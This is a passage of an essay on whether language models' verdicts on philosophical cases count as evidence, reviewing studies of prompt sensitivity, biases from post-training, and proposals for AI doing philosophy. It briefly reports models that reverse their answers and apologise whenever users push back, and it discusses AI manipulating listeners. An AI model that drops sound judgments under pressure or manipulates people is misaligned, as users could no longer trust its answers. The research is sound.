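| Gettier's wording, but the president has now told Smith that the job is his, and Smith has counted his own ten coins | Does not know | Knows |

A model that gave the answers in the last column would at least be sensitive to whose coins Smith had counted. But it could have learned from philosophers which details matter, so we should also ask it about distinctions that philosophers have rarely discussed, such as the difference between being tactless and being rude. Austin preferred such subjects for much the same reason.

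Failures are harder to interpret. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) retold the trolley problem as an aeroplane crash, and most models' answers were inconsistent with those they gave to the classic wording. The models may have recalled the classic answer, or the new setting may have changed something that would also affect people. To tell which, researchers would have to give both versions to human participants.

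Another method is to remove the literature from the training text. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a model on 260 billion words and word-parts of English published before 1931, more than thirty years before Gettier's paper. They also trained a twin on recent web text, with the same design and amount of computation. If the pre-1931 model answered that Smith doesn't know, that answer could not have come from Gettier or his critics. If only the twin gave that answer, the literature would be the likely source, provided the older model could follow the story.

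That proviso matters because the older model does worse than its twin on standard tests, even on questions that would have made sense in 1930. Its training data also seems to include some later text, since the model has some information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Researchers should use the base version, because Levine and colleagues used recent Claude models in post-training, which could have introduced modern verdicts.

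Even a perfect cutoff at the end of 1930 would leave some philosophy in the training data. In *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), Bertrand Russell described a man who believes that the late Prime Minister's last name began with a B. The belief is true, because the Prime Minister was Henry Campbell-Bannerman, but the man holds it because he thinks the Prime Minister was Balfour. Russell wrote that nobody would call this knowledge. A model trained on that book could apply the same verdict to Smith, though it would have only one example to learn from instead of hundreds.

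## How models' verdicts compare with human ones

We can compare a model's verdicts with people's, whether the model's come from recall or from judgment. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (Pizzochero and Dellaferrera 2025) does this for scientific realism, the view that successful science describes what the world is really like, including things nobody can perceive. Its main rival, instrumentalism, treats theories as tools for classifying and predicting.

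Henne and colleagues surveyed 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science, who rated 30 statements from 0 to 100 for how right they sounded. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera gave the statements to OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo 535 times, each time telling it to play one of the participants. The prompt for a physicist gave the person's field, years of research, and whether the work was theoretical or experimental, basic or applied. The prompt for a philosopher gave the position the person had chosen in the debate. OpenAI released the model before the survey appeared, so the model could not have memorised the results.

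Averaged across statements, the simulated physicists' mean rating differed from the real physicists' by 8.4 points, and the gap for philosophers was 8.9. For physicists, the gap was only 0.3 points on "Electrons exist", but 24.6 on the claim that general relativity is a tool for prediction and does not reveal an underlying order of nature. The real physicists were more realist than the real philosophers, and the simulated groups differed in the same direction, but by less.

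The result for philosophers is less impressive because a prompt that names someone's position reveals much of what that person will say. For physicists, the 8.4-point gap is fairly small but not negligible. If Henne and colleagues had surveyed another 384 similar physicists, the two groups' averages would typically have differed by less than three points by chance, even if everyone had answered either 0 or 100.

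The model also differed from people more in the spread of its ratings than in their average. People's ratings of a statement mostly either piled up near one end of the scale or spread evenly across it, while the model's clustered around the middle of their own range. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, was larger for people by about 15 points among physicists and 12 among philosophers. If half of all physicists rated a statement at 10 and the other half at 90, a model that answered 50 every time would match their average exactly, but it would express an opinion that no physicist holds and miss the split that would interest a philosopher.

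Pizzochero and Dellaferrera also found the model's views more coherent than people's, by 7.7 points for physicists and 5.0 for philosophers on a scale with a maximum of 50. But their coherence score treats agreement with instrumentalism as disagreement with realism, then rises as a respondent's ratings get closer together. Someone who rated everything 50, the midpoint, would get the highest possible score, so the model's advantage may come partly from avoiding the ends of the rating scale. Even if the model's views were more coherent, that would not make its answers better data. If people feel drawn to both sides of a question, as Knobe argues they often do, a simulation that removes the conflict removes evidence that there is a problem.

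### Contested causes

*Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models* (Vervoort and Nikolaev 2025) reports tests of models' verdicts about causation. Philosophers study such verdicts with neuron diagrams, popularised by David Lewis, in which "neurons" make one another fire or stop one another from firing. In the best-known diagram, C and A both fire. C makes D fire, and D makes E fire. C also stops B from firing. Otherwise, A would have made B fire, and B would have made E fire. It seems clear that C caused E to fire and that A did not. Yet without C, E would still have fired, because A would have made it fire through B. The case is therefore a counterexample to the simple theory that one event causes another only if the second would not have happened without the first.

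Vervoort and Nikolaev put 25 diagrams into words, with a sentence for each link, for example that B would follow A unless C occurred at the same time as A. They asked whether the last event occurs and what causes it to occur or not. GPT-3.5 found the correct causes for only one diagram. The later models did better:

| Model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 13 | 2 | 10 |
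| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 14 | 9 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 | 15 | 0 |
| o3-mini | 2 | 11 | 12 |

GPT-4's row is not strictly comparable with the others because Vervoort and Nikolaev asked the newer models for short answers naming only the earliest causes.

Vervoort and Nikolaev counted an answer as correct if it matched the verdict in L. A. Paul and Ned Hall's book on causation. For diagrams not in the book, they used their own verdicts. They suspect that most people, and perhaps even philosophers, would score lower than the best models, but their study had no human participants.

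To grade the answers consistently, Vervoort and Nikolaev also worked out a new definition of "cause" that gives the intuitive verdict on every diagram in the test. They did not use the models' answers as evidence for it. Roughly, to test whether C caused E, we imagine that C did not fire but that whatever C actually blocked on side routes stays blocked. In the example, B then stays silent, so E does not fire, and C counts as a cause.

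Some of the errors had little to do with causation. In one diagram, E occurs unless F does. GPT-4 correctly worked out that F does not occur, but then concluded that E does not occur either. All the models also did much worse on the most complicated diagrams. Philosophers had not discussed these diagrams, so we cannot tell whether the models did worse because the diagrams were complex or because they had been relying on the literature for the others.

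Vervoort and Nikolaev reworded nine of the diagrams and found that few answers changed, which they take as a sign of stability. But their shorter version of the best-known case states that C "causes D to occur, which subsequently causes E to occur", and then asks for the causes of E, so a model can find the answer in the question itself.

For one diagram, Paul and Hall reach no final verdict. GPT-4 named C as a cause, and Vervoort and Nikolaev call this correct, although their definition needs a small change to agree. Philosophers might have learned something new from a model's verdict here. How much weight the verdict deserves depends on how reliable the model is on cases that people have settled, and GPT-4 got 13 of 25 fully right.

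### Changes that matter and changes that do not

A good judge changes a verdict when the facts of the case change, but not when only an irrelevant detail of the wording changes. Researchers have found models failing in both ways.

Dillion and colleagues (2023) reported that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios had a correlation of 0.95 with people's. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) changed the meaning of 30 of these scenarios by altering a few words in each. For example, they changed "Cut the beard off of a local elder to shame him" to "to shave him". They had 374 Americans who passed an attention check rate either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). The instructions warned that strange wording was not an error. They gave the same instructions, with some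 rated examples, to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 and Centaur, a version of Llama further trained on about 10 million human answers from psychology experiments.

On the original scenarios, each model's correlation with people was between 0.97 and 0.99. On the reworded ones it fell to between 0.46 and 0.64. People's average rating of a scenario moved by 2.20 points after the rewording, Centaur's by 1.25, Llama's by 1.18, GPT-3.5's by 0.75 and GPT-4o mini's by 0.42. For example:

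| Scenario | People | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 | 3.86 |
| Campaigning to release rightfully convicted prisoners | −1.35 | 3.81 |
| Taking a shortcut in a marathon in order to win | −2.51 | −3.80 |
| Running in a marathon in order to win | 1.22 | −3.90 |

We can tell without a survey that the last of these ratings by GPT-4o mini is wrong. The near-perfect correlations on the original scenarios also look less impressive given that most of those scenarios describe something plainly kind or plainly cruel. A judge who only sorted the kind acts from the cruel ones would get a high correlation.

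Schröder and colleagues conclude that models generalise to text with similar wording rather than similar meaning, and that psychologists should not use them as participants. The results for the two GPT models fit this explanation, but those for Llama and Centaur, whose ratings moved more than half as much as people's, fit it less well. This suggests a weakness of particular models rather than a limit on everything that learns from text. Either way, their advice to check a model against human answers in every new application holds. It matters especially in philosophy, because thought experiments are unusual by design and often depend on a single detail, such as whose coins Smith counted.

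The opposite failure appears in work on the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed and which must kill one group or another. Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, reported that models' preferences were broadly like people's, such as favouring humans over pets. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, reproduced the result for the chat version of Llama 2 with 50,000 dilemmas, then replaced the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". With the new labels, the model nearly always chose (B) or gave no valid answer, and almost all of its apparent preferences reversed.

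Oh and Demberg traced the reversal to a flaw in the dilemmas. In about three quarters of those that set pets against humans, "Case 1" was the option that spared the pets, so a model that always chose "Case 1" would seem to prefer pets. They balanced the options and made further changes that should not affect anyone's moral opinion. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed.

| Change to the prompt | Llama 2 (7B) | Mistral (7B) | Llama 3 (8B) | Llama 3.1 (70B) |
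|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels "(A)" and "(B)" | 53 | 38 | 36 | 20 |
| The two options swap places | 52 | 78 | 43 | 19 |
| Two vertical bars between sections | 25 | 12 | 28 | 11 |
| Instruction to use one word ends as a question | 69 | 9 | 30 | 11 |

If a model chose at random between two options, about half of its answers would change when the options swapped places. Mistral changed 78% of its answers because it mostly gave the same label after the swap. Oh and Demberg generated the models' answers with some randomness, so a few would have changed even with an identical prompt. But this cannot explain much of the 78%, since rephrasing the instruction as a question changed only 9% of Mistral's answers.

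The models were accurate and stable when one option was plainly better, so the instability arose where values conflict, which is where philosophers would most like a second opinion. The largest of the four models was the most stable overall. Larger models also did better in *The Bias is in the Details* (2025), which found familiar human biases in 17.8% to 57.3% of decisions across 45 models. Using a larger model reduced bias by up to 39.5%, and using a more detailed prompt reduced it by up to 14.9%.

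Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared models directly with people. According to Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, their first study gave the same questions to GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 and a representative sample of 285 Americans. The questions were 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow assisted suicide, and 9 problems that set self-interest against the common good. The models favoured inaction more strongly than people did in the moral dilemmas, and were more altruistic in the other problems.

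A second study, with 474 people, asked logically equivalent questions in different wordings. For example, an adviser who answers "no" to "Should I report my firm?" should answer "yes" to "Should I keep quiet?" Most of the models leaned towards "no" whichever way the question was worded, so their advice could reverse with the wording. People showed no such bias. The same pattern appeared in a third study, in which 491 people and the models judged everyday quarrels adapted from a Reddit forum.

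Cheung and colleagues then looked for the source of the two biases by comparing versions of Llama 3.1. The version with ordinary chatbot post-training had both biases, while the base model and Centaur had neither. So the biases probably came from training the model to give answers that people like rather than from human writing about ethics.

This complicates the use of even the most familiar verdicts. If we ask a chatbot whether the surgeon should kill the healthy visitor to save five patients, it will very likely say "no". Sound moral judgment would produce that answer, but so would recall of the literature, a bias towards inaction or a bias towards the word "no". We could test for the last bias by also asking whether the surgeon should leave the visitor alone. To separate the other explanations, we would need cases that the model has not seen before and in which most people reject doing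 nothing.

### Uniform answers

Early models hardly varied in their answers to some philosophical cases. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023), in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, repeated 14 psychology experiments with text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the GPT-3.5 generation, running it about 1,000 times on each. They could not analyse six of them because nearly every run gave the same answer to a crucial question, a pattern they called the "correct answer" effect. The six included the trolley problem and Joshua Knobe's story of a company vice president whose decision has a side effect, which people tend to call intentional if it is harmful and unintentional if it is helpful.

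Even nearly uniform answers could depend on the order of the choices. In an experiment on politics, the model described itself as conservative in 99.6% of runs, but as liberal in 99.3% when Park and colleagues reversed the order. Of the eight experiments they could analyse, the model reproduced the original finding in three. The large human replication project that the experiments came from had reproduced four of the eight.

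The models in later studies were less extreme but still more uniform than people. When Pizzochero and Dellaferrera gave GPT-3.5-turbo different personas, its answers varied, but much less than those of the real physicists and philosophers. In the study by Schröder and colleagues, people disagreed sharply about campaigning to release rightfully convicted prisoners. Their ratings had a standard deviation of 2.93 on a scale from −4 to +4, compared with 0.07 for ten answers from GPT-4o mini. These figures are not quite comparable, because the first measures variation between people and the second measures variation between one model's repeated answers. They are also weak evidence about models released since 2024. But they show that sampling a model repeatedly does not recreate the range of opinion in a population.

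Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, point to one likely cause. Models learn to predict words, so they tend to reproduce the most frequent patterns of word usage in their training text. A model that reliably gives the majority's verdict on Smith, or the most common use of "know", will therefore underrepresent competent speakers who differ. An ordinary-language philosopher would want to hear from those speakers, because Austin thought disagreements about what to say could reveal different ways of classifying things.

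Different models sometimes disagree. Xu, Zhu and Yan gave nine models ethical dilemmas involving characteristics such as those protected by discrimination law, in 50,400 trials, and found that preferences differed with the type of model and the kind of dilemma. In an informal test, *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey*, five models from different companies answered questions from a survey of professional philosophers. All five accepted that free will is compatible with determinism and that the standards for "knowing" vary with context, though philosophers remain divided on both. But GPT-4o would push the man off the footbridge, while DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 and Grok-2 would not.

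### Predicting people and judging cases

Models can be quite good at predicting how people will respond. Stanford HAI's *Social science moves in silico* describes work by Luke Hewitt and colleagues, who had GPT-4 simulate how a representative sample of Americans would respond to 476 experimental treatments. The predicted effects correlated with the measured ones at 0.85. The model was as accurate on studies published after its training, so it was not just recalling results.

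Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, tested simulated participants on three foreign-policy experiments, some with individuals and some with groups. The simulations got the direction of people's responses right but could misjudge the size. Zhu and colleagues recommend using them to choose which treatments to test on human groups. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) makes a related point in its title, that realistic-looking simulated data don't show that a model can estimate an experiment's results.

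Results on moral dilemmas are mixed. *A moral Turing test* compared two early GPT-3.5 models with 30 people on a well-known set of dilemmas. The models reproduced the familiar human tendency to be more accepting of sacrificing one person to save several when the killing is less personal. But Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim (2025), in *Human Realignment*, found a "pronounced mismatch" between GPT's decisions and people's on the trolley problem and similar cases. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet dilemmas from human studies, some still under review, with exactly the same wording. Its title reports patterns that depend on context and go beyond a general leaning towards utilitarian answers.

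An experimental philosopher could use such predictions to test a story before paying participants to read it, or to find the wording most likely to confuse them. She would still need participants, because researchers can establish that a simulation is good only if they have enough human results, as *LLMs as behavioral study participants* (2025) points out.

If a model predicted people's verdicts perfectly, its answer that Smith lacks knowledge would be excellent evidence that most people think so. Whether Smith lacks knowledge would be as uncertain as before, because inferring what is true from what people think depends on the people's reliability, not the model's. In the bat-and-ball puzzle, a perfect simulation of an ordinary crowd would give the ball's price as ten cents, though the correct answer is five. Similarly, reproducing people's preference for less personal ways of killing makes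 a model better at predicting their verdicts, but if that preference is a mistake, it makes the model's own verdicts on the dilemmas worse.

For the same reason, a mismatch with human averages does not by itself count against a model's judgment. The models in Cheung and colleagues' study may have been right to be more altruistic than Americans. Their contradictory answers to questions worded in opposite ways do count against them, because a judge who recommends both reporting the firm and keeping quiet is wrong whatever the truth is. Consistency tests can therefore expose some bad judges even when there are no agreed answers, but they cannot show that a judge is good, since consistent opinions can still be false.

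The importance of a model's agreement with people depends on what the verdicts are evidence for. On Goldman's view, philosophers use verdicts to study human concepts, so a model that predicts people's verdicts well is a useful instrument. For philosophers who want to know about knowledge or rightness itself, a model's agreement with people on settled cases is some evidence that it would also judge unsettled cases well. That evidence is weak if the model could have copied the settled verdicts, and weaker if its answers change when the options are relabelled.

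### Asking one model many times

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested five models on moral questions in 3,000 calls, which takes about an hour and costs about $30. But a thousand answers from one model are far less informative than answers from a thousand people.

Repeated runs of a model all use the same weights, so they don't count as verdicts from different judges. If 700 of 1,000 runs give the verdict that Smith lacks knowledge, this shows that the model gives that verdict about 70% of the time, not that 700 judges agree. Running the model more times to confirm the verdict is much like buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that its reports are true, which is Wittgenstein's example of a useless check. Extra runs do help to measure how consistently the model answers.

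A standard formula in statistics expresses the difference. If the errors of any two answers have a correlation of r, then n answers give as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With r = 0, a thousand answers count as a thousand. With r = 0.01, they count as about 91, and with r = 0.1 as about 10. With r = 0.5 they count as about 2, and no number of further answers would raise this above 2. When all the runs give the same answer because of the same weights, as with text-davinci-003 on the trolley problem, r is close to 1 and a thousand runs count as one.

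People's errors are correlated too, and the possibility of a shared error limits the weight of even a unanimous survey. But people have had different teachers, languages and experiences, so some of their mistakes cancel out. Giving one model many personas does not provide that variety. The 535 simulated physicists and philosophers were all GPT-3.5-turbo's predictions of what various people would say, so any misconception it had about physicists could affect hundreds of them at once.

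Asking several models is better than asking one, but by less than it seems, because their developers train them on overlapping text and reward them for similar kinds of answer. The five models' agreement about free will may therefore have a common source. Disagreement is more informative. GPT-4o would push the man and four other models would not, so at least one of them is wrong if the question has a single right answer.

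Even researchers who only want to predict people's answers gain little from large numbers of simulated participants. *Validating language models as study participants* describes methods that combine human and simulated answers, using the human ones to correct the simulated ones. In the few existing demonstrations, the simulated answers added at most about 15% to the effective size of the human sample, even when they far outnumbered the human answers. At that rate, a survey of 400 people would be as precise as one of 460.

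## Whether models weigh philosophical data well

Like a student who has memorised a textbook, a model could give the accepted verdict on every case in the literature and still be bad at philosophy. To decide whether knowledge is justified true belief, a philosopher has to notice which cases, facts of usage and truisms bear on the question, including some that nobody has mentioned. She has to give each some weight without treating any as beyond doubt, and recognise when something new should change her mind.

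### Having data and using them

Suppose a user asks a model whether explaining a fact is just deducing it from truths that include a law of nature. If the model says yes, then retracts that answer as soon as the user mentions a flagpole and its shadow, it already had the relevant datum but failed to use it.

Tests of moral reasoning point to gaps of this kind. The MoReBench paper (2025) scored models' reasoning about ethical scenarios against human-written criteria and concluded that the models were still limited. But *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) reports that models have substantial moral knowledge, and that even some smaller ones reason well when researchers draw the reasoning out better. This is encouraging for researchers, who can try many prompts, but less useful to someone who needs to hear about the flagpole case and doesn't know to ask.

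Models have also had trouble giving a verdict a steady weight. Ye, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools*, interviewed 21 professional philosophers in the United States, some of whom found it easy to talk a model into contradicting itself within one conversation. The models apologised effusively without seeming to appreciate the mistake, and their answers changed too easily to have any "weight". Those were models of the GPT-4 generation, so the interviews are now history, but they suggest a test that would suit any model. We could ask for a verdict on Smith and then challenge it in different ways:

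| Challenge | What a good judge does |
|---|---|
| The user insists, without giving a reason, that Smith knows | Keeps the verdict, perhaps with slightly less confidence |
| A large study shows that the verdict depends on which story people read just before | Trusts the verdict less, but does not conclude that Smith knows |
| A well-supported theory implies that Smith knows, and explains why people think otherwise | May give up the verdict |
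| The user corrects the story: the president promised Smith the job, and Smith counted his own coins | Says that Smith, as now described, knows |

A model would be giving the verdict no weight if it reversed its answer every time it was challenged, and infinite weight if it never did. Responses to the challenge from theory are the hardest to grade, because philosophers disagree about how strong a theory must be to overrule a verdict about a case, so a model could respond sensibly and still get a bad mark from half its graders.

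### Capability and disposition

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026), Joe Carlsmith wrote that an AI system would need two separate things, the ability to do philosophy that people would endorse on reflection and the disposition to do that kind rather than another. Carlsmith is a philosopher at Anthropic, which makes Claude, but he was writing only for himself.

Carlsmith sees philosophy partly as a way of extending concepts to unfamiliar cases. People learn the word "know" in ordinary circumstances and then have to decide whether it applies to Smith in Gettier's example. AI researchers call a similar problem out-of-distribution generalisation, where a system has to cope with inputs unlike those it trained on. Carlsmith says that philosophers typically give intuitions "substantive but finite" weight as they look for a reflective equilibrium, and may also count the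 simplicity and appeal of general principles.

His main example is manipulation. Brainwashing is clearly manipulative, but an emotional speech is a much less clear case. An AI system that could predict how a listener would respond to each possible wording would face many cases that no human speaker has faced. It could not always rely on asking people what they think, because their answers might depend on how it phrased the question.

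Carlsmith expects AI systems to become good at weighing philosophical data by default, eventually. He reasons that a system better than people at everything would be better at this too, and would know how people would extend the concept of manipulation. Some evidence suggests that the skill grows with general ability. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) ranked models by how closely their judgments of philosophical arguments matched a human rater's scores. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, and larger ones better than smaller ones, although safety training might have made models worse at questioning widely accepted ideas. However, the ranking measures only agreement with the human rater, who may sometimes be wrong.

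The disposition to act on human concepts is harder to get than knowledge of them. An anthropologist can learn to predict exactly which foods a community will call taboo, and still eat them. Similarly, a system might know how people would apply "manipulation" to new cases but act on a different concept. Carlsmith also allows that an inhuman concept of honesty, which he calls "schmonesty", might lead to the same behaviour as ours in all the cases that matter in practice. But the cases that call for careful philosophy are often those where small differences between concepts change behaviour.

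Carlsmith asks for "human-like" philosophy rather than simply correct philosophy because he doubts that every question has one correct answer. For example, there may be several equally good ways to extend existing moral practices to the question of whether people may use pigs in medical experiments. People may still want the extension to be in some sense their own, even if they cannot describe their way of extending those practices. Carlsmith leaves open which people's way should count.

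This changes the role of the data. If rightness has a nature of its own, as the metal lead does, human intuitions are evidence about it, and a system with different intuitions might provide useful additional evidence. If people's reflective judgments settle what is right, a system with different intuitions is responding to something other than rightness. Carlsmith's goal suits the second possibility better. If rightness has its own nature, a system could extend our concepts just as we would and repeat our mistakes. He guards against this by asking for what people would endorse *on reflection*, but we then need to know what counts as good reflection. Jackson's appeal to mature folk morality faced the same difficulty.

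Carlsmith thinks that most philosophical errors are survivable. People constantly make them without disaster, on questions from whether a hot dog is a sandwich to whether a remark was dishonest. It also doesn't take subtle philosophy to see that an AI system should not kill people. He worries about errors that nobody could later correct, and thinks widespread manipulation could be one.

### Wei Dai's comparison with hands

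Carlsmith admits that philosophy may be unusually hard to evaluate. A forecaster can wait to see what happens, or practise on shorter-term forecasts, but no later event settles a question in ethics. Philosophers sometimes reach a consensus, but it could be wrong.

Wei Dai, who is self-taught in both AI and philosophy, had already given this difficulty more weight in an early 2024 forum post, *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*. Image generators of the time were good at most things but notoriously bad at hands, which they drew with six fingers or two thumbs, partly because clear pictures of hands made up little of their training data. Dai points out that good philosophy is scarce too, and that the training data contains a lot of unhelpful material labelled "philosophy".

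But hands are much easier to fix. Anyone can recognise a bad one, developers can photograph as many good ones as they need, and anatomists understand how hands work. Nobody can quickly produce more good philosophy or explain exactly what makes it good, and it is hard to tell whether a model's philosophy has improved.

The argument from scarcity seems to be the weaker half of Dai's case. Most mathematical writing is routine, yet AI systems have produced proofs far beyond it, partly because a computer can check a proof and developers can reward the model for a correct one. If we could reliably recognise good philosophy, developers could reward that too, and the small amount of it in the training data would matter less. So the case depends mainly on the claim that good philosophy is hard to recognise, which Carlsmith largely accepts.

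The difficulty could also threaten the capability that Carlsmith expects by default. By definition, a system that outdoes people at everything outdoes them at philosophy. It doesn't follow that a system will be good at philosophy if it outdoes people at mathematics, programming and forecasting, the skills for which developers have clear feedback.

In the discussion below the post, Dai worried that small improvements might give people a false sense of security. Almost nobody trusted AI systems to do philosophy at the time, Dai said, but many people might start to if the systems seemed to improve more than they had, and it could be hard to talk them out of it.

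One reader doubted that philosophers agree on what good philosophy is. An analytic philosopher, who prizes explicit argument, may call a passage in the style of Jacques Derrida bad philosophy. A phenomenologist, who studies how things appear in experience, may say that her own work isn't philosophy at all. Dai's partial plan is to first work out what the members of both traditions are doing. Dai guesses that if this takes too long, AI developers will select the training text by their own taste.

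### Graders who train better graders

People can often recognise better philosophy than they can produce. A reader may be quite sure that Derek Parfit, one of the most influential moral philosophers of the last century, is doing excellent work that the reader could never have done. Bentham's Bulldog suggests building on this ability step by step:

1. Philosophers design tests, grade models' philosophical work, and developers modify the models to earn better grades.
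2. If philosophers can judge work above their own level, this should eventually produce models that are somewhat better than most philosophers.
3. Those models grade the next generation, which grades the one after it, and so on.

The graders would assess how well a model reasons, not whether they agree with its conclusions. A sufficiently absurd conclusion, such as that the earth is flat, would still count as a sign of bad reasoning. Developers could also train several series of models separately. If the different series reached the same answers, that would be a reason to trust them.

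The plan can tolerate a lot of random error. Suppose that in each round a grader compares two versions of a model, one a step better and one a step worse, and picks the better one only 60% of the time. After 50 rounds the model will have gained about ten steps, with 30 forward and 20 back. Systematic error is much more dangerous. If the first graders mistake confident prose for good reasoning, the second generation will learn to write confidently. It may also learn to reward confidence when it grades, and then the error grows with every round.

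*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes training in which language models rewarded their own moral arguments. The training made them decisive but easily swayed. This is a bad combination for weighing philosophical data, because a decisive answer sounds as if the model has considered the objections.

AI graders have done well where success is easy to define. *Into the Unknown* (2026) used them to assess papers that AI agents had written on open scientific problems, with criteria written before the scientists had seen any of the papers. The AI graders agreed with the scientists in all 41 judgments of whether a paper had followed the direction it was supposed to take. But the criteria missed or misjudged some of the scientists' criticisms, mostly those that required subjective evaluation, and they missed the most in the papers that the scientists criticized most. Most criticism in philosophy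 requires subjective evaluation. A typical objection to a paper about knowledge is that its distinction is not the one that matters, and nobody could write a criterion for that in advance.

Bentham's Bulldog considers the possibility that equally good reasoners could reach different conclusions. Perhaps the ideal Kantian is neither better nor worse than the ideal utilitarian, in which case the series of models might never converge. Bentham's Bulldog thinks this is far from obvious, since anyone who gets good enough at biology can see that evolution is true. But biologists can examine fossils and genes, and a person could not see that evolution is true just by becoming better at arguing. Convergence would also be weaker evidence that the models were right if they had all learned from the same text and shared its errors.

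Grading the reasoning but not the conclusions creates a further problem when a philosopher's starting points are themselves judgments. If a model starts from the judgment in Kelly and McGrath's example, that people should kill at random, and argues from it with great skill, a grader must either give it a high mark or mark it down for its starting point, which is grading agreement. Random killing is an easy case because the judgment resembles the belief that the earth is flat. It is much less clear how to grade a model that treats it as obvious that Smith knows in Gettier's case.

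### Choosing a way of reasoning by its record

Bentham's Bulldog also describes a plan by Carl Shulman, and calls it arguably the most promising. Developers would train several superintelligent systems to follow different "epistemic constitutions", or general policies for forming beliefs. One system might give more weight to intuitions and another to simplicity. They might also differ in whether they trust verdicts about cases or general principles, and in how they use empirical evidence to draw conclusions about non-empirical questions. Developers would test the systems on questions with checkable answers, in fields such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting, and then put the philosophical questions to those that did best.

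The plan would use an experiment to replace an argument among philosophers, such as the one over whether simplicity can outweigh a verdict on a case. The experiment would show which policy gets more right answers on questions where we can tell which answers are right.

However, the best policy in one field may be a bad one in another, because the weight a judgment deserves depends on how reliable it is. Suppose a system learns from forecasting that when an expert's judgment conflicts with a theory, the judgment has an 80% chance of being right. As in the earlier calculation, one contrary verdict then lowers the probability of a philosophical theory from 0.7 to about 0.37, so the system gives up the theory. But suppose that verdicts on strange moral cases are right only 55% of the time. The probability should then be (0.7 × 0.45) / (0.7 × 0.45 + 0.3 × 0.55), or about 0.66, and the system should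 have kept the theory. A better policy would estimate the reliability of each kind of judgment separately. A system could learn these figures from its mistakes in mathematics and forecasting, but for moral verdicts it would run into Cummins's problem of calibration.

Bentham's Bulldog raises a different form of this danger. A system may succeed on checkable questions mostly by finding simple theories that fit the data, but success in ethics may require starting with the right intuitions. One hopeful answer is that training a system to superintelligence might also give it accurate intuitions. For example, people often neglect the scale of a problem because they can't picture large numbers, and a superintelligent system presumably wouldn't make that mistake.

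That answer works for someone who already believes, contrary to John Taurek, that five lives outweigh one. If Taurek was right, part of what looks like neglect of scale is an accurate moral judgment, and a system without it would be missing a piece of evidence. We can't call an intuition a bias until we know something about what is true in that area. We can use arithmetic to check the intuitive answer to the bat-and-ball problem, but a system's record in physics is no evidence about whether Taurek was right.

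Several systems might also do equally well on all the checkable questions and still disagree about ethics. Bentham's Bulldog suggests combining the views of the best ones, so that the peculiarities of any single constitution do less harm. This seems sensible, though we still would not know which of them is right.

### What philosophers have made of AI's work

The plans concern future systems. Bentham's Bulldog says that current models answer philosophical questions better than most undergraduates but not as well as doctoral students or professional philosophers.

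A team led by Yibo Meng interviewed 16 philosophy scholars and students every year from 2023 to 2025 and had them rate anonymous answers to philosophical questions, some written by people and some by AI. Justin Weinberg (2026) reports in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* that the participants first resisted AI, then accepted it as a tool, and finally denied on principle that it could do genuine philosophy, citing its lack of understanding, embodiment and responsibility. But in the blind ratings they credited AI answers with a kind of originality usually associated with human philosophers.

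Weinberg, who runs the philosophy news site Daily Nous, notes that this could be "defensive goalpost-moving". The researchers suggest that using AI made the participants think harder about what philosophy is. Either could be true of some participants. The ratings also need careful interpretation, because an answer can look original to a reader who hasn't met its source, and models are trained on far more text than any person has read. An earlier account, Meng, Ye and colleagues' *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* (2025), listed originality among AI's significant shortcomings. Because the study had only 16 participants and the two summaries differ so much, it is weak evidence about how original the answers were. It is better evidence that philosophers' opinions of AI in general may not match their opinions of its work when they don't know who or what produced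 it.

*Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research* (Weinberg 2026) reports that peer-reviewed journals have published AI-written articles. One journal knowingly published an article that was largely the work of AI, while others have received large numbers of AI-generated submissions, many of which Strohmaier describes as of dubious quality. A published article shows that a model directed by a person can produce work that a journal accepts. It doesn't show how often the model succeeds, or whether the model or the person identified the objections that mattered.

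The AI Philosophy Competition may provide better evidence. Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley organised it, with funding from Forethought Research. Entrants could submit up to three essays on any philosophical topic by 31 October 2026. AI had to do most of the writing, with some human guidance allowed, and entrants had to report how they produced the essays. The judges include David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves and Herman Cappelen, and the results are due at the end of January 2027. Since entrants choose what to submit, the winning essays will show what AI can do at its best rather than what a user should expect from asking one question. The reports may be as informative as the essays, because they should show how much of the weighing people did.

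Graham Clay and Caleb Ontiveros want to make the weighing visible. They are building a system called Pensatura. *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay 2026) describes its aim as "philosophy on demand" for people with consequential decisions to make, such as an AI laboratory deciding how much authority to give a research system that helped to design its own tests. The prototype, which so far covers philosophical questions about AI research, searches sources, develops arguments, looks for objections, and keeps a record that later inquiries can use or challenge. Each argument in the record lists its premises and states how they support the conclusion, and that statement is also open to objection.

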